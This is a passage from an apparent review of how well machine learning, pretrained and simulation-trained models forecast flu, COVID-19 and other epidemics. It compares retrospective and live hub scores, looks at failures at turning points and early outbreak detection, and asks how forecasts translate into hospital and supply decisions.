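Pretraining on flu admissions reduced forecast error for both PatchTST and iTransformer, but the percentage reduction did not consistently grow with the horizon. PatchTST's error fell by 4% at one week and 6% at four, while iTransformer's fell by 15% at one week and 10% at four. Jafari and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps most at three and four weeks. This is true of the absolute reduction in error, but all errors are larger at those horizons.

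Even pretraining on unrelated data can help. With PatchTST, Californian road traffic data produced almost two-thirds as much improvement as flu admissions data, but with iTransformer it produced only about an eighth as much.

The results include neither a persistence baseline nor a hub ensemble. ARIMA is the only simple comparator, and at four weeks it was barely better than always predicting the historical average, so beating it at that horizon is weak evidence of skill. At one week, ARIMA beat every version of Chronos in the study. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Chronos because, at least in a separate one-week test, it had no training on flu data while its rivals trained on years of it.

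The team also forecast hospital admissions, for which they had only about three years of data. A very small neural network trained from scratch beat PatchTST and iTransformer, even when those two also had the outpatient data, although pretraining should be most valuable when data are this scarce. MultiFoundationCore again came first, with an error 5% lower than the small network's when both used outpatient data.

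*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison, covering 15 models and 40 datasets on eight diseases. The models range from a naive forecast to Chronos-2 and TimesFM, a pretrained model from Google. The pretrained models generally did best, but the others ran at their default settings, and some neural networks were trained on series of only 60 to 100 observations. Careful tuning might have narrowed the gap, though a health department without modelers couldn't do that tuning. The benchmark has no hub ensemble and uses archived series, such as US measles cases from 1940 to 1979, instead of counts as first reported.

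Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) forecast hand, foot and mouth disease and found a pattern similar to the one in the RespiCast replay. ARIMA matched the best pretrained model one step ahead, but TimesFM did best at five steps. This makes sense because the latest count contains most of the useful information about next week, while knowing how waves usually develop becomes more useful at longer horizons.

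Findings are mixed. Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues, in *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation in infectious disease*, tested five pretrained models on diseases including influenza, RSV and dengue, and reported strong short-term accuracy. The team that built Mantis, a model trained on simulations, tried an earlier version of Chronos and found it too uncompetitive to include in their results.

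### Models trained on simulated epidemics

Road traffic can teach a model about cycles and peaks, but not that an epidemic slows as people become immune. Mantis, from the University of Michigan, learns this from simulated outbreaks. In the simulator for diseases that spread between people, each susceptible person's rate of infection on day *t* is

$$\lambda(t) = \beta(t)\,s(t)\,m(t)\,\frac{I+\alpha A}{N}.$$

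Here *I* and *A* are the numbers of infectious people with and without symptoms, α is the infectiousness of people without symptoms relative to those with symptoms, and *N* is the population. The transmission rate β changes at random dates to produce new waves, *s* varies with the season, and *m* allows for superspreading. A susceptible person is infected on a given day with probability 1 − *e*^(−λ), which is about 1% when λ is 0.01. The simulator then distorts the true counts with underreporting and delays, as real surveillance does. Mantis trained on more than 400 million simulated days and no real data.

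Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025), in *Mantis*, tested it on COVID-19 deaths in US states early in the pandemic. As far as they could, they used the data available at the time. The errors and WIS here are relative to persistence:

| Forecaster | Relative absolute error | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.65 | 0.63 | 91% |
| CDC ensemble | 0.66 | 0.61 | 90% |
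| UMass-MechBayes | 0.67 | 0.63 | 93% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 0.82 | 0.75 | 84% |

Mantis had a lower absolute error than every model in the hub, which Dudley and colleagues emphasize. But it led the ensemble by only 0.01, and the ensemble had the better WIS, so it is fairer to call the two tied. A tie is still impressive for a model trained without any real COVID-19 counts.

The test involves hindsight, though, because the developers built the simulator after the pandemic. They included repeated waves and spread by people without symptoms, and they describe some of the simulated outbreaks as COVID-like. A modeler in January 2020 would not have known how much weight to give these features. Archiving old data does not remove this kind of hindsight, which comes from the design of the simulator.

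For the other diseases, Mantis was compared with two standard statistical methods and a neural network, but not with a hub ensemble. On local flu admissions, Mantis had a relative WIS of 0.86, while the other three scored between 1.00 and 1.33, so none of them beat persistence. Mantis's 14% improvement on persistence is therefore more informative than its first place.

Dudley and colleagues also report that Mantis's error relative to persistence was lower at eight weeks than any hub model's at four weeks. But persistence forecasts usually get less accurate further ahead, which makes a low relative error easier to achieve at eight weeks. Their comparison of raw errors is sounder. Mantis's raw error at eight weeks was below the median hub model's at four weeks.

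To measure how much the simulations contributed, the team trained the same network on real COVID-19 data alone. Its error rose by 262%, which would make it more than twice the error of the persistence forecast. A network of that size was bound to do badly with only a few months of data, so the experiment shows that Mantis needs simulations. It does not show that training on simulations works better than using a small model suited to the data.

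The diffusion model Influpaint, by contrast, did worse when trained on simulations alone than on real records alone. Its simulated seasons came from a few flu models, whereas Mantis had a far larger and more varied set of simulations. A mixture may be the best choice where real data exist. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) describes a model that was trained on both simulated and real outbreaks and did better in zero-shot tests than general time-series models.

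Mantis joined a local forecasting hub in Michigan for the 2025–26 season. In *Reservoir*, Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026) released the simulator and reported that public health agencies in several countries now use Mantis to follow outbreaks. The paper cites Mantis's accuracy on past data from 16 diseases, not its scores on live forecasts.

### Language models that read text

A model that uses only case counts cannot account for a new variant or a school closure until the counts change. PandemicLLM, from Johns Hopkins and Duke universities, is an attempt to use such news earlier. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) explains that PandemicLLM turns case data, policy descriptions, reports on variants and population data into a written prompt. Its developers then trained a language model to predict the category of each state's hospitalization trend one and three weeks ahead.

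The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence reimagines infectious disease forecasting* says that the tool it describes outperforms the best existing methods. This is hard to compare with forecast hub results, because the tool predicts categories and the weighted interval score (WIS) needs quantiles. Categories are also less useful for planning, since "large increase" could mean either 40% or 200%. *EpiLLM* (2025) notes that the additional data these models use are often scarce or confidential.

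The evidence for PandemicLLM comes from a pandemic that was over by the time the tool appeared, so its language model may have been trained on text describing how events turned out. *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Chinese disease reports from January 2009 to February 2025, and the text such models train on probably covers much of that period. Testing on archived case data doesn't solve this problem, because the training text may still describe the outcomes.

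*Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs* (Makkuni and Joshi, April 2026) tested a language model on COVID-19 hospitalizations in 60 Pennsylvania counties. The model received the last eight weekly values and forecast the next one. Its forecasts followed the broad trends but did not consistently beat simple rules, including persistence, which repeats the last value. Each value was a 14-day average that shared seven days with the previous week's value, which smooths the series and makes persistence harder to beat.

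The study also tested a hybrid in which the language model predicted next week's intensive care beds, ventilator use and searches about loss of smell, and a standard regression turned these predictions into a hospitalization forecast. In several settings, the hybrid made fewer large errors than the regression without the language model, but it did not always beat simpler methods. The regression was a weak baseline because it had to estimate five coefficients from eight weeks of data. The study did not include a hub ensemble for comparison, and its archived counts may include later corrections.

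Neither this study nor the one by Jafari and colleagues tested whether reading news improves a forecast. The Pennsylvania prompts contained only a county name and eight numbers. TimeLLM adapts GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to numerical series, and in Jafari and colleagues' test it received no policy or variant reports. Both results are good reasons not to ask a language model to continue a list of numbers, but they are weak evidence about whether a current model could use a report of a new variant to improve a forecast.

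So far, language models have had their clearest live success as programmers, in Google's system.

### Influpaint's retrospective and live scores

Influpaint has entered FluSight since 2022–23, so its results on past data can be set beside live ones:

| Season | Test | Rank by WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Live | 24th of 27 | 29% | 72% |
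| 2023–24 | Retrospective | 5th of 33 | 48% | 85% |
| 2024–25 | Live | 1st of 36 | 15% | 53% |
| 2024–25 | Retrospective | 8th of 43 | 51% | 85% |

Between live and retrospective testing, Influpaint's rank moved in opposite directions in the two seasons. The live and retrospective ranks are not strictly comparable, because the sets of competing models differed and the retrospective tests used one later version of Influpaint throughout. On relative WIS, Influpaint's live rank in 2024–25 was 11th, close to its retrospective rank.

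The difference in coverage is much more consistent. In the retrospective tests, Lemaitre and Lessler gave Influpaint final counts, and its intervals were nearly the right width. In live use, the intervals were far too narrow in both seasons. Influpaint makes no allowance for later corrections to the latest counts, which probably explains part of the gap. Changes to the model between versions may explain the rest.

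Final counts may also explain Influpaint's apparent lead over CDC's ensemble. In the retrospective test for 2024–25, Influpaint's total WIS was 19% lower than the ensemble's, about as much as one of Delphi's models gained from final counts that season.

Diffusion models can capture how weeks are related, an advantage that hub scores don't measure. Chronos-2 gives separate quantiles for each week. If these imply a 10% chance of exceeding a hospital's capacity in each of the next four weeks, the chance of exceeding it at least once could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, depending on how the weeks are related. Influpaint generates 512 complete seasons, so a planner can count how many exceed capacity. That estimate is only as reliable as the model's intervals, which were poor in live use.

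### How much to infer from a win on past data

The studies differ in how much they guard against a misleading win:

| Study or model | Persistence or hub baseline | Hub ensemble | Data as first reported | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Jafari and colleagues | No | No | Yes | None reported |
| EpiCastBench | Yes | No | No | None reported |
| Mantis | Yes | For COVID-19 only | For COVID-19, as far as possible | Michigan hub, no scores reported |
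| Makkuni and Joshi | Yes | No | Not stated | None reported |
| Influpaint, retrospective test | No | Yes | No | FluSight since 2022–23 |

Newer systems are still tested on past data. *EpiGuard* (2026), which describes an early-warning platform built on AI agents, tests its forecasts on the last fifth of historical series from China and the United States.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the safeguards matter. Suppose one new model in five would really beat a hub's ensemble in live use, and that 90% of those also beat it on past data. Suppose half of the other models beat it on past data too, because of corrected counts and design choices made with hindsight. A reported win then raises the chance that a model is really better from 20% to only 31%:

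$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.31.$$

If using archived data and fixing the model in advance cut the rate of false wins from 50% to 20%, the chance that a win is real rises to about 53%. The RespiCast replay is closest to this case. A win over ARIMA or an untuned neural network is even weaker evidence, because many models that beat those would lose to an ensemble.

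A win on past data suggests that a model deserves a live trial, and may be evidence that it beats persistence at longer horizons. It is not enough to justify replacing an ensemble or trusting the model's stated uncertainty. A live trial of Chronos-2 would need little computing time, since it can forecast 100 series in under a second on a mid-range graphics processor.

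## Accuracy at turning points and in new diseases

A live trial usually produces an average score for the season, which can hide failures at onsets and peaks. A state has only about one onset and one peak per winter for each disease.

Suppose flu admissions have been growing by 25% a week and have just reached 32,000. They will peak at 40,000 next week and then fall by 20% a week. One forecaster assumes the recent growth will continue, and another uses the last count as the forecast.

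| Weeks ahead | Actual admissions | Continue the growth | Repeat the last count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 32,000 | 50,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 25,600 | 62,500 | 32,000 |

The growth rule was very accurate while the counts were rising. Its three-week-ahead forecast is now 144% too high, while the cruder rule's is 25% too high. Forecasters could not have predicted the turn from the counts alone, because the counts look the same at 32,000 whether the wave is about to turn or will grow for another month. They would need other information, such as an estimate of how many people are still susceptible.

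### Missed rises and falls

CDC reports that the 50% and 95% intervals of its flu ensemble missed both the rise in late December 2025 and the fall in mid-January 2026. Over the whole season, the ensemble still beat the persistence baseline in every jurisdiction. Google's first place is also a season-long result, so it doesn't show how well its system forecast those weeks.

The evaluation of 9.7 million US COVID-19 case forecasts used estimates of the reproduction number to sort the weeks in each place into rising, peak, falling and low phases. Most models were more accurate in peak and low phases than in rising or falling ones, and they were least accurate in rising phases. The better scores at peaks probably reflect how little counts change once growth has stopped, so they are weak evidence that forecasters predicted the peak two or three weeks ahead.

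While cases were rising or falling, the persistence baseline beat many of the teams, but only because its intervals were wide. The teams' models often predicted the direction of change correctly but gave too narrow a range for its speed. The hub's ensemble was one of only two forecasts that beat the baseline in all four phases, but its intervals were also too narrow. In November 2020, fewer than half of the states' case counts fell inside its 95% intervals one week ahead. In December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, counts in most places fell outside those intervals at every horizon. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts that month because of these repeated failures.

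Deaths were easier to forecast than cases, but the errors still grew quickly with the horizon. At 20 weeks, forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths had three to five times the error they had at one week. The average WIS for the shorter horizons (lower is better) shows an odd pattern:

| | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence baseline | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Models that beat it | 11 | 19 |
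| Range of their scores | 24.9–34.3 | 39.9–65.2 |

The best score was 30% below the baseline's at one week and 43% below at four weeks. The models' advantage over the persistence baseline grew at longer horizons, even though their forecasts became less accurate.

The ensemble also lost its advantage in forecasting deaths when trends were steep. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, so combining the models did not cancel their errors. The ensemble's worst four-week forecasts were for early December 2020, and 15 of 26 other models did better that week.

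In Germany's 2024–25 hub, Schienle found forecasts well calibrated overall, but many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. Part of the flatness may come from forecasting each week separately. Suppose admissions will reach 1,000 in one of three weeks, each equally likely, and 600 in the other two. Each week has a one-in-three chance of 1,000, so the median forecast is 600 for all three. The medians form a flat line, even though every possible season peaks at 1,000. Those medians are correct, but a hospital manager who reads them as a likely season will plan for too few patients. The early downturn, which came two or three weeks too soon for severe infections, is harder to excuse.

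### Why the turns are hard to predict

People change their behavior when an epidemic gets worse, and the change can end the wave. But only seven of the 28 COVID-19 death models in the hub's evaluation, and three of the 26 case models, included an assumption that social distancing and similar behavior would change during the forecast period.

Immunity and new variants also matter, and their effects are hard to separate from changes in reporting. In August 2025, CDC expected the winter's COVID-19 peak to be similar to the previous one or higher, according to its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. The peak was less than half as high as the previous one, at 2.0 hospitalizations per 100,000 people compared with 4.2. CDC suggests that a large summer wave had left many people immune, that no variant good at escaping immunity had spread widely, and that the disease may have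 become milder. Hospitals may also have tested or reported less. CDC doesn't choose between these explanations, which would have different consequences for the next forecast.

The forecast of when COVID-19 would peak was much better. CDC's scenario models had put the peak around January 10, and it came in the week ending January 4. RSV, however, peaked in late February, later than its usual peak in December or January. The outlook's main prediction was that the combined peak for COVID-19, flu and RSV would be within 20% of the previous winter's. This was correct, since the combined peak was 15% lower. Most of the patients counted in that peak had flu, so the total hid the large error for COVID-19.

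Machine learning also has few past waves to learn from. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* (Meyer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for flu admissions. Five years of weekly counts from 50 states come to 13,000 numbers, but they cover at most five winter waves, which rise and fall at similar times in many states. A model can learn a lot from such data about how one week's count relates to the next, but very little about what ends a wave.

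### When past patterns break

The pandemic disrupted both flu and visits to doctors, which made it a hard test for models that rely on past seasons. In a retrospective study, researchers used four statistical and neural network methods to forecast the share of US outpatient visits for influenza-like illness from February 2021 to May 2022. They trained each method once on data going back to 2010 and once on data from 2020 onward.

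A very simple method, exponential smoothing, did best. In its plainest form it keeps a running level ℓ and updates it with each new observation *y*:

$$\ell_t = a\,y_t + (1-a)\,\ell_{t-1}.$$

Exponential smoothing uses the latest level, a weighted average of past weeks, as its forecast. If the smoothing parameter *a* is 0.5, the newest week gets half the weight, the week before a quarter and the one before that an eighth, so last year's figures have almost no effect. This was an advantage in a period when last year's figures were misleading. With the shorter training data, exponential smoothing ranked in the top half of the models for about 75% of state forecasts.

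Before the pandemic, the neural network had forecast influenza-like illness well. Trained on the shorter data series, it ranked in the top tenth of models for nearly a quarter of the state forecasts, but it also often ranked near the bottom. A health department could not have known in advance whether its forecast would be one of the good ones or one of the bad ones.

This was a small network with a single hidden layer, and modern systems such as Chronos-2 have far more varied training, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to neural networks in general. But the weakness isn't confined to small networks. Flusion, the winner of 2023–24, relied heavily on the week of the season and the time from Christmas, which are excellent predictors in a normal winter but would mislead the model if a new strain arrived in May.

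### Building the end of a wave into the forecast

Forecasters may be able to correct this weakness. Adding data from internet searches, medical claims and online surveys modestly improved some COVID-19 case forecasts, while wastewater data gave mixed results. Another approach is to build into the model what epidemiologists know about how waves end.

Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, call their version epimodulation. It takes the depletion of susceptible people from mechanistic models and applies it to the output of any model. If the original forecasts for the coming weeks are ŷ₁, ŷ₂ and so on, the adjusted forecast for week *h* is

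$$\tilde{y}_h = \hat{y}_h\, e^{-\theta(\hat{y}_1+\hat{y}_2+\dots+\hat{y}_h)}.$$

The more admissions the model predicts in total, the more the formula pulls the later weeks down. The single new number, θ, sets how strong the pull is. Suppose a model expects 25% growth a week:

| Weeks ahead | Original forecast | Adjusted, θ = 0.001 | Adjusted, θ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 82 |
| 2 | 125 | 100 | 80 |
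| 3 | 156 | 107 | 73 |
| 4 | 195 | 110 | 62 |

The wave levels off within the month with the smaller value and is already falling with the larger one. Gibson and colleagues choose the value of θ that would have reduced the errors of earlier forecasts for the same place.

They tried this on three standard methods. Besides ARIMA, these were Holt-Winters, a form of exponential smoothing that can follow a trend, and splines, which fit a smooth curve. The table gives the reduction in average absolute error for hospital admissions:

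| Disease and method | All weeks | Peak period | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, ARIMA | 10.0% | 19.0% | 3.9% | 12.3% |
| COVID-19, Holt-Winters | 12.5% | 23.3% | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| COVID-19, spline | 8.2% | 19.8% | −2.0% | 11.3% |
| Flu, ARIMA | 17.6% | 23.9% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Flu, Holt-Winters | 17.7% | 24.4% | 9.6% | 21.2% |
| Flu, spline | 23.2% | 28.2% | 16.0% | 26.5% |

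The method improved the published forecasts of the US COVID-19 hub's ensemble by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% in the weeks before and during peaks. That is a good improvement for one extra parameter, especially since the ensemble already included mechanistic models.

The test was retrospective, though, and the "peak period" for flu ran from November 2022 to March 2023, which is most of a season. The method can also only lower forecasts, because its factor can't exceed 1. It can help a model that overshoots a peak, but it would have made the ensemble's low forecasts of December 2025 even lower. It is also of little use in the first wave of a new disease. In a simulated epidemic, Gibson and colleagues found that θ stayed at zero until growth began to slow, so the forecasts didn't change until then. The clear improvement came later, before the second peak.

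### Warnings for familiar diseases

A hospital may care more about when a wave will start and peak than about the exact number of admissions. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine learning system built to predict this timing. It combines Google searches with official data and uses a vote among several algorithms to predict whether an onset or a peak is coming. The system ran live in all 50 states from August 2024 through the 2024–25 season, covering influenza-like illness, flu admissions and RSV admissions. It detected 98% of onsets, about five weeks ahead on average, and 97% of peaks, about two weeks ahead. More than 82% of its warnings were correct.

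If each state had one onset for each of the three measures, or 150 in all, the system would have caught 147 of them and raised up to about 32 false alarms. That is an impressive record for a live test, and onsets are when the hubs' forecasts do worst.

The detection rate is less informative than the lead time, however. Flu and RSV arrive nearly every winter, so someone who predicted an onset every October would also "detect" almost all of them. The system has to outperform a calendar, or a simple rule such as raising the alarm after three weeks of growth. Garrido-Garcia and colleagues say that it reduces the uncertainty about timing from 10–20 weeks to 2–6 weeks, which would be a real gain over the calendar. But the system was tested in only one season, and the claim that it could also monitor emerging threats goes beyond that test.

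CDC made a similar-sounding claim in October 2026. According to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026), a new CDC website identifies outbreak peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches at state level, and up to a week and a half earlier in local communities. *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks* (Halliburton, 2026) links the claim to the agency's epidemic trend maps, with examples from Missouri. The probability that flu was growing was above 99% for the state but 58% for one group of counties, a level CDC labels "not changing".

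These maps show something different from a predicted peak date. CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* gives the probability that infections are growing now, meaning that the current reproduction number, *R*ₜ, is above 1. CDC estimates it by dividing today's infections by the recent infections that could have caused them:

$$R_t = \frac{I_t}{\sum_s \omega(s)\, I_{t-s}}.$$

Here *I* is the daily number of infections, and ω(*s*) is the share of onward infections that happen *s* days after a person catches the virus. For flu, with an average of about 3.5 days between one infection and the next, growth of 25% a week corresponds to an *R*ₜ of about 1.12. When *R*ₜ falls below 1, infections have peaked, and hospital admissions should peak somewhat later.

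Nobody can count infections directly, so CDC works backward from emergency department visits. CDC's *Behind the Model* explains that a statistical model corrects the latest visit counts for late reports, then forecasts visits two weeks ahead. People with flu reach an emergency department about five days after infection on average, so most visits from today's infections haven't happened yet. The estimate of today's infections therefore depends partly on a short forecast, and it can go wrong at a sudden turn for the same reasons as any other forecast. The model also assumes that the curve is smooth, which prevents false swings but may delay recognition of a real one.

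CDC found that the new method predicted visits one week ahead at least as well as its predecessor in the 2024–25 season. CDC's descriptions of the tool don't give a false-alarm rate, but a range can be worked out from the labels. "Likely growing" means a probability between 75% and 90%, so if the probabilities are accurate, between one in ten and one in four of those labels will be wrong. The tool may well be useful to a local health department, but it is evidence of the value of timely data and a good statistical model more than of the value of AI.

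### Was BlueDot first to detect COVID-19?

When a disease is new, the first evidence is usually a few odd reports in a local language. The best-known claim of success concerns BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports, official notices and airline ticket data. The Next Web (2020) notes that early press reports credited it with the first warning of COVID-19. Two Associated Press reporters doubted this and put together a timeline. With other records, it looks like this:

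- On December 30, 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals about unexplained pneumonia. The notices leaked online, and doctors in the city discussed the cases in chat groups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*.
- The same day, a volunteer in Taiwan who had been reading Chinese social media emailed an editor at ProMED, a network of health professionals that circulates outbreak reports. The editor looked for confirmation and found it in a Chinese reporter's work, as the Hoover Institution's *National Security Task Force May 2021 Report* (2021) recounts.
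- At 11:12 that night, HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, sent a short alert.
- About 30 minutes later, ProMED sent a more detailed one, according to Fox Business' *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?*
- On December 31, BlueDot alerted its clients.

HealthMap's automated system sent the first public alert outside China, half an hour before the human network did. BlueDot's alert came after both. All three depended on doctors in Wuhan who had already noticed the disease.

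BlueDot claims that it was ahead of the authorities, and puts its lead over the World Health Organization (WHO) at five days in one place and nine in another. BlueDot sent its alert on December 31, and WHO (2020) dates its first social media post on the outbreak to January 4 and its first formal notice to January 5. The five-day figure is therefore correct for the formal notice, but the nine-day figure matches neither date. Both figures compare a private alert with a public announcement. WHO records that its China office found the Wuhan commission's public statement on the same day as BlueDot's alert, and that WHO's monitoring platform also picked up the ProMED report that day.

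BlueDot has a better case for its next step, which was using the airline data to predict where the virus would spread. The Hoover Institution credits it with getting this right. Such predictions are useful, and a volunteer network would struggle to provide them as quickly.

An alarm also has to show how serious a threat is, as well as come early. HealthMap rated the Wuhan cases 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, below the level for serious diseases. Readers of that alert had no way of knowing it would matter more than others with the same rating. John Brownstein, HealthMap's co-creator, told Fortune (2020) that such systems need constant retuning, and they still rely on people to look into each case.

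The rarity of new pandemics makes false alarms almost unavoidable. If a share *p* of the reports a system reads are the start of something serious, and it flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

If a system flags 98% of serious events and 1% of harmless ones, about 99% of its alarms will be real when half the reports it reads are serious, but only about 1% will be real when one report in 10,000 is serious. This is why the 82% achieved for winter outbreaks can't be carried over to new diseases, even if the software is equally good at both. People with local contacts, like ProMED's, have to check the alarms to find the 99 in every 100 that are false. HealthMap and ProMED work together, and ProMED's editors read the automated systems' reports when deciding what to send out.

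### Forecasting a new disease after detection

Forecasters have the least data when a disease is new. *Forecasting new diseases in low-data settings using transfer learning* (2022) explains that building a realistic mechanistic model requires knowing how the disease spreads and how long immunity lasts, which nobody knows at first. Machine learning requires fewer such assumptions but needs large amounts of data, which don't exist yet either. The paper examines using knowledge of related diseases to get around this, much as Mantis was trained on simulated ones.

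Such methods have hardly any live record to judge them by. The US COVID-19 hub opened in April 2020, and its evaluation of death forecasts starts late that month with four models, when the first wave was already declining. The evaluation therefore misses the wave's rise and peak, when officials had the least information.

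## From accurate forecasts to lives saved

A more accurate forecast improves health only if it reaches someone in time and that person trusts it enough to do something they would not otherwise have done. The action must still be able to change the outcome, and its benefit must outweigh the harm and expense of acting on false alarms. If each of four steps had an 80% chance of success (the forecast arrives in time, it is trusted, it changes a decision, and the new decision helps), the forecast would make a difference only 41% of the time.

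Hub scores don't measure any of these steps. CDC's *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season* says its COVID-19 ensemble is meant to help decision-makers anticipate the burden on health care and prepare for surges, but doesn't report whether they did. Makkuni and Joshi point out that repeating the last value often gives the lowest error, so a forecast can score well even though it can never warn of a rise. They recommend also checking whether a model's forecasts are usually too low and whether they lag behind events.

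### When to act on a forecast

The cost-loss model shows what a forecast is worth to one user. Suppose a hospital can prepare for a surge at a cost *C*, for instance by booking extra nurses, and loses *L* if a surge comes and it has not prepared. If the probability of a surge is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Preparing is therefore worthwhile when

$$pL > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

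A hypothetical hospital has surges in 20% of weeks. Preparing costs it 1 unit and a surge it hasn't prepared for costs 4, so it should prepare when the probability of a surge is above 25%. Without a forecast, that probability is 20% every week, so its best plan is never to prepare. The table compares never preparing with using a forecast that warns of 60% of surges and gives a false alarm in 10% of weeks without a surge, and with using an upgraded forecast that warns of 70%. The last column assumes that preparing prevents only half the loss from a surge.

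| Plan | Cost of preparing | Cost of unmet surges | Total per week | Total if preparing prevents half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always prepare | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Forecast with 60% hits | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Forecast with 70% hits | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Perfect forecast | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The first forecast saves 0.28 a week and the upgrade only another 0.06, so having a usable forecast matters nearly five times as much as improving it. The savings also depend heavily on how well the hospital responds. If preparing prevents only half the loss, the first forecast saves just 0.04 a week, and the hospital would gain far more from a better response than from a better forecast.

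The same forecast can be of no use to a different hospital. The chance of a surge is 60% after an alarm from the 60% forecast and 10% without one, so the alarm should change a hospital's decision only if its *C*/*L* is between 0.10 and 0.60. A hospital that would lose 20 times the cost of preparing if a surge caught it unprepared should prepare whenever the chance of a surge is above 5%. Because the chance is 10% even without an alarm, that hospital should prepare every week, whatever the forecast. The upgrade widens the useful range slightly, to between about 0.08 and 0.64.

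A forecast that gives probabilities is more flexible than a yes-or-no alarm because each hospital can apply its own threshold, but the probabilities have to be accurate. If a model's intervals are too narrow, it may put the chance of a surge at 10% when it is really 30%, and the hospital in the example will wrongly do nothing.

Many decisions are about how much to prepare. If each extra bed costs *C* and each patient without a bed costs *L*, the hospital should provide enough beds to meet demand with probability 1 − *C*/*L*. If *C* is 1 and *L* is 4, the right number of beds is the forecast's 0.75 quantile. The hospital has no direct use for the other 22 quantiles that a hub collects. The WIS averages over all 23, which is like averaging over many imaginary users with different costs and losses. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues,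 2023) points out that statisticians chose the usual equal weights because they approximate a standard score, not because they suited any public health decision.

### Scoring forecasts by how well they allocate supplies

Gerding and colleagues developed a score for one particular decision, how to divide a limited supply among several places. Suppose an agency has *K* units of something, such as ventilators, and wants as few patients as possible to go without. According to a given forecast, the best plan gives every place the same probability of having enough. The agency finds the probability level at which the places' quantiles add up to *K*, and sends each place its quantile. If place *i* receives *x*ᵢ units and turns out to need *y*ᵢ, the allocation score is

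$$\sum_i \max(0,\,y_i-x_i) \;-\; \max\Big(0,\,\sum_i y_i-K\Big).$$

The score is the number of patients who went without a unit, minus the number who would have gone without one even under perfect foresight because there were too few. It therefore measures the avoidable shortage, and lower is better.

In one example, a forecast puts the average need at 1 unit in one place and 4 in another, with the same shape of uncertainty in both. Dividing 10 units according to this forecast gives the places 2 and 8. They actually need 1 and 10, so the second is 2 short. One of those shortages was unavoidable, because 11 patients needed 10 units, and the allocation score counts only the other, so it is 1. A forecast with averages of 2 and 8 would produce the same allocation and score, although its WIS would be different. Allocation scoring rewards a model for getting the relative needs of places right,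 even if its overall level is wrong.

They applied the score to COVID-19 forecasts for January 3, 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave, made two weeks earlier. An imaginary agency had 15,000 units for the 50 states and Washington, D.C., where 19,581 people entered hospital that day. These are four of the ten models:

| Method | Average WIS (rank) | Allocation score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 91 (1st) | 995 (3rd) |
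| JHUAPL-Bucky | 102 (2nd) | 1,358 (8th) |
| CU-select | 133 (4th) | 669 (1st) |
| COVID-19 hub ensemble | 159 (5th) | 873 (2nd) |
| Division by population, no forecast | – | 865 |

JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS, but allocating by its forecasts would have left about twice as many patients avoidably short as allocating by CU-select's. Too much would have gone to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were too low in general, which worsened its WIS, but they captured the differences between states better.

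Over 13 weeks the two rankings were more alike, and the same four models led both. More strikingly, the agency could have done well without any model. Dividing the supply by population gave an average score of 464, and only the hub's main ensemble did better, at 389, an advantage of 75 units out of 15,000.

This was an exercise, and no agency divided supplies this way. The teams also didn't know anyone would score them on allocation, and might have forecast differently if they had. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model with a better WIS would lead to better decisions or improve on a simple rule.

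### What happened when people used forecasts

Several organizations have described how they used forecasts or epidemic models. Their evidence of benefit varies:

| Decision | Comparison | Who gives the account |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staffing and equipment in New Mexico | None | The modelers |
| Beds and elective surgery at a hospital in São Paulo | None | The hospital |
| COVID-19 restrictions in Austin, Texas | Other parts of Texas, without adjustment | Modelers and city officials |
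| Sites for a COVID-19 vaccine trial | The company's original schedule | The developers and the company |
| Dengue control in Mexico | Districts with alarms but no outbreak | Program staff and research partners |

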